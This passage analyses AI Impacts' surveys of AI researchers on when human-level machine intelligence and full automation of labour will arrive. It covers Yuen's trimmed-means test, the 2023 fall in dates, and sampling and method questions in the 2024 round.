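Trimming usually removes 20% of the answers from each end, though the team didn't give the share it used in the published table of results. In the 2023 data, trimming 20% would leave only answers between 7 and 50 years. The choice between the two codes for "never" would then not affect the result, because those answers would be removed under either code.

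Yuen's test compares two trimmed means. Its statistic is

*T* = (*x̄*ₜ₁ − *x̄*ₜ₂) / √(*d*₁ + *d*₂), with *d* = (*n* − 1)*s*² / (*h*(*h* − 1))

Here *h* is the number of answers left after trimming, and *s*² is the variance of all *n* answers after winsorising, which replaces each trimmed answer with the nearest one that remains. The team used a bootstrap version of the test, which uses repeated random draws rather than a standard table to estimate how large *T* would often be by chance.

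The trimmed mean was 12.5 years lower in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The *t*-statistic was 4.96, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. Grace and colleagues report a *p*-value of .0001. For FAOL, the fall was 37.5 years, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62 years.

These figures are changes in the wait, so a little over one of the 12.5 years is the time between the two rounds. The mean curve's wait fell by almost the same amount, about 13 years, so curve fitting can't have produced the fall in the published date. But the test covers only one form of the question and doesn't measure changes at the extremes. If the proportion of respondents answering "never" had doubled from 2% to 4%, trimming would have removed nearly all trace of it.

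The same test on the 32 narrow tasks that appeared in both rounds found seven significant changes at the 5% level, all towards earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. Among the occupations, the date for AI researchers moved 22 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. Respondents in 2023 evidently expected earlier dates in several areas, not just for HLMI.

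### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, five and 18 years earlier than in the 2023 survey. Portfolio gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, as AI Impacts first published it, and keeps 2061 for the 2016 round and 2047 for the 2023 round.

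The team again invited authors from the same six venues, this time from 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% in the previous round. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

That step removed 23% of the respondents, far more than any exclusion in 2023. If the people removed would have given HLMI a probability ten points lower or higher on average than the other respondents, keeping them would have moved the date by a year or two. Removing them was surely right if they didn't belong to the population, but a similar unnoticed mistake in an earlier round would make the two samples less alike.

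Using the same venues also doesn't guarantee the same population. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. If such researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, having too few of them makes the date later, and this effect may grow with each survey.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the five-year fall. If AI Impacts showed the HLMI question to the same share of people as in 2023, it received nearly 1,000 answers, and the error on the difference between the two dates would be less than three years either way.

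It is unclear whether AI Impacts calculated the 2042 date in the same way as 2047, because Portfolio describes neither the curve fitting nor the averaging. AI Impacts announced the reanalysis and its open-source code on 16 December 2024, the same month as the survey, and Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. Even if AI Impacts used the code for the 2042 date, the method would remain uncertain, since the code can also fit gamma curves and take their mean.

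The reported dates are only weak evidence of which method AI Impacts used. HLMI and FAOL still have separate dates, so AI Impacts seems not to have adopted his proposal to merge them in the headline result. The dates for 2016 and 2023 are unchanged, which suggests the original method, but AI Impacts may have copied them from earlier publications. The return to 2059 for the 2022 round isn't evidence of a new method, because the original method also gave that date.

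A difference of only five years is small enough that a change of method could matter. If 2042 comes from a median curve, it should be compared with the 2023 median, which is roughly 2049 based on the raw answers. The fall would then be about seven years.
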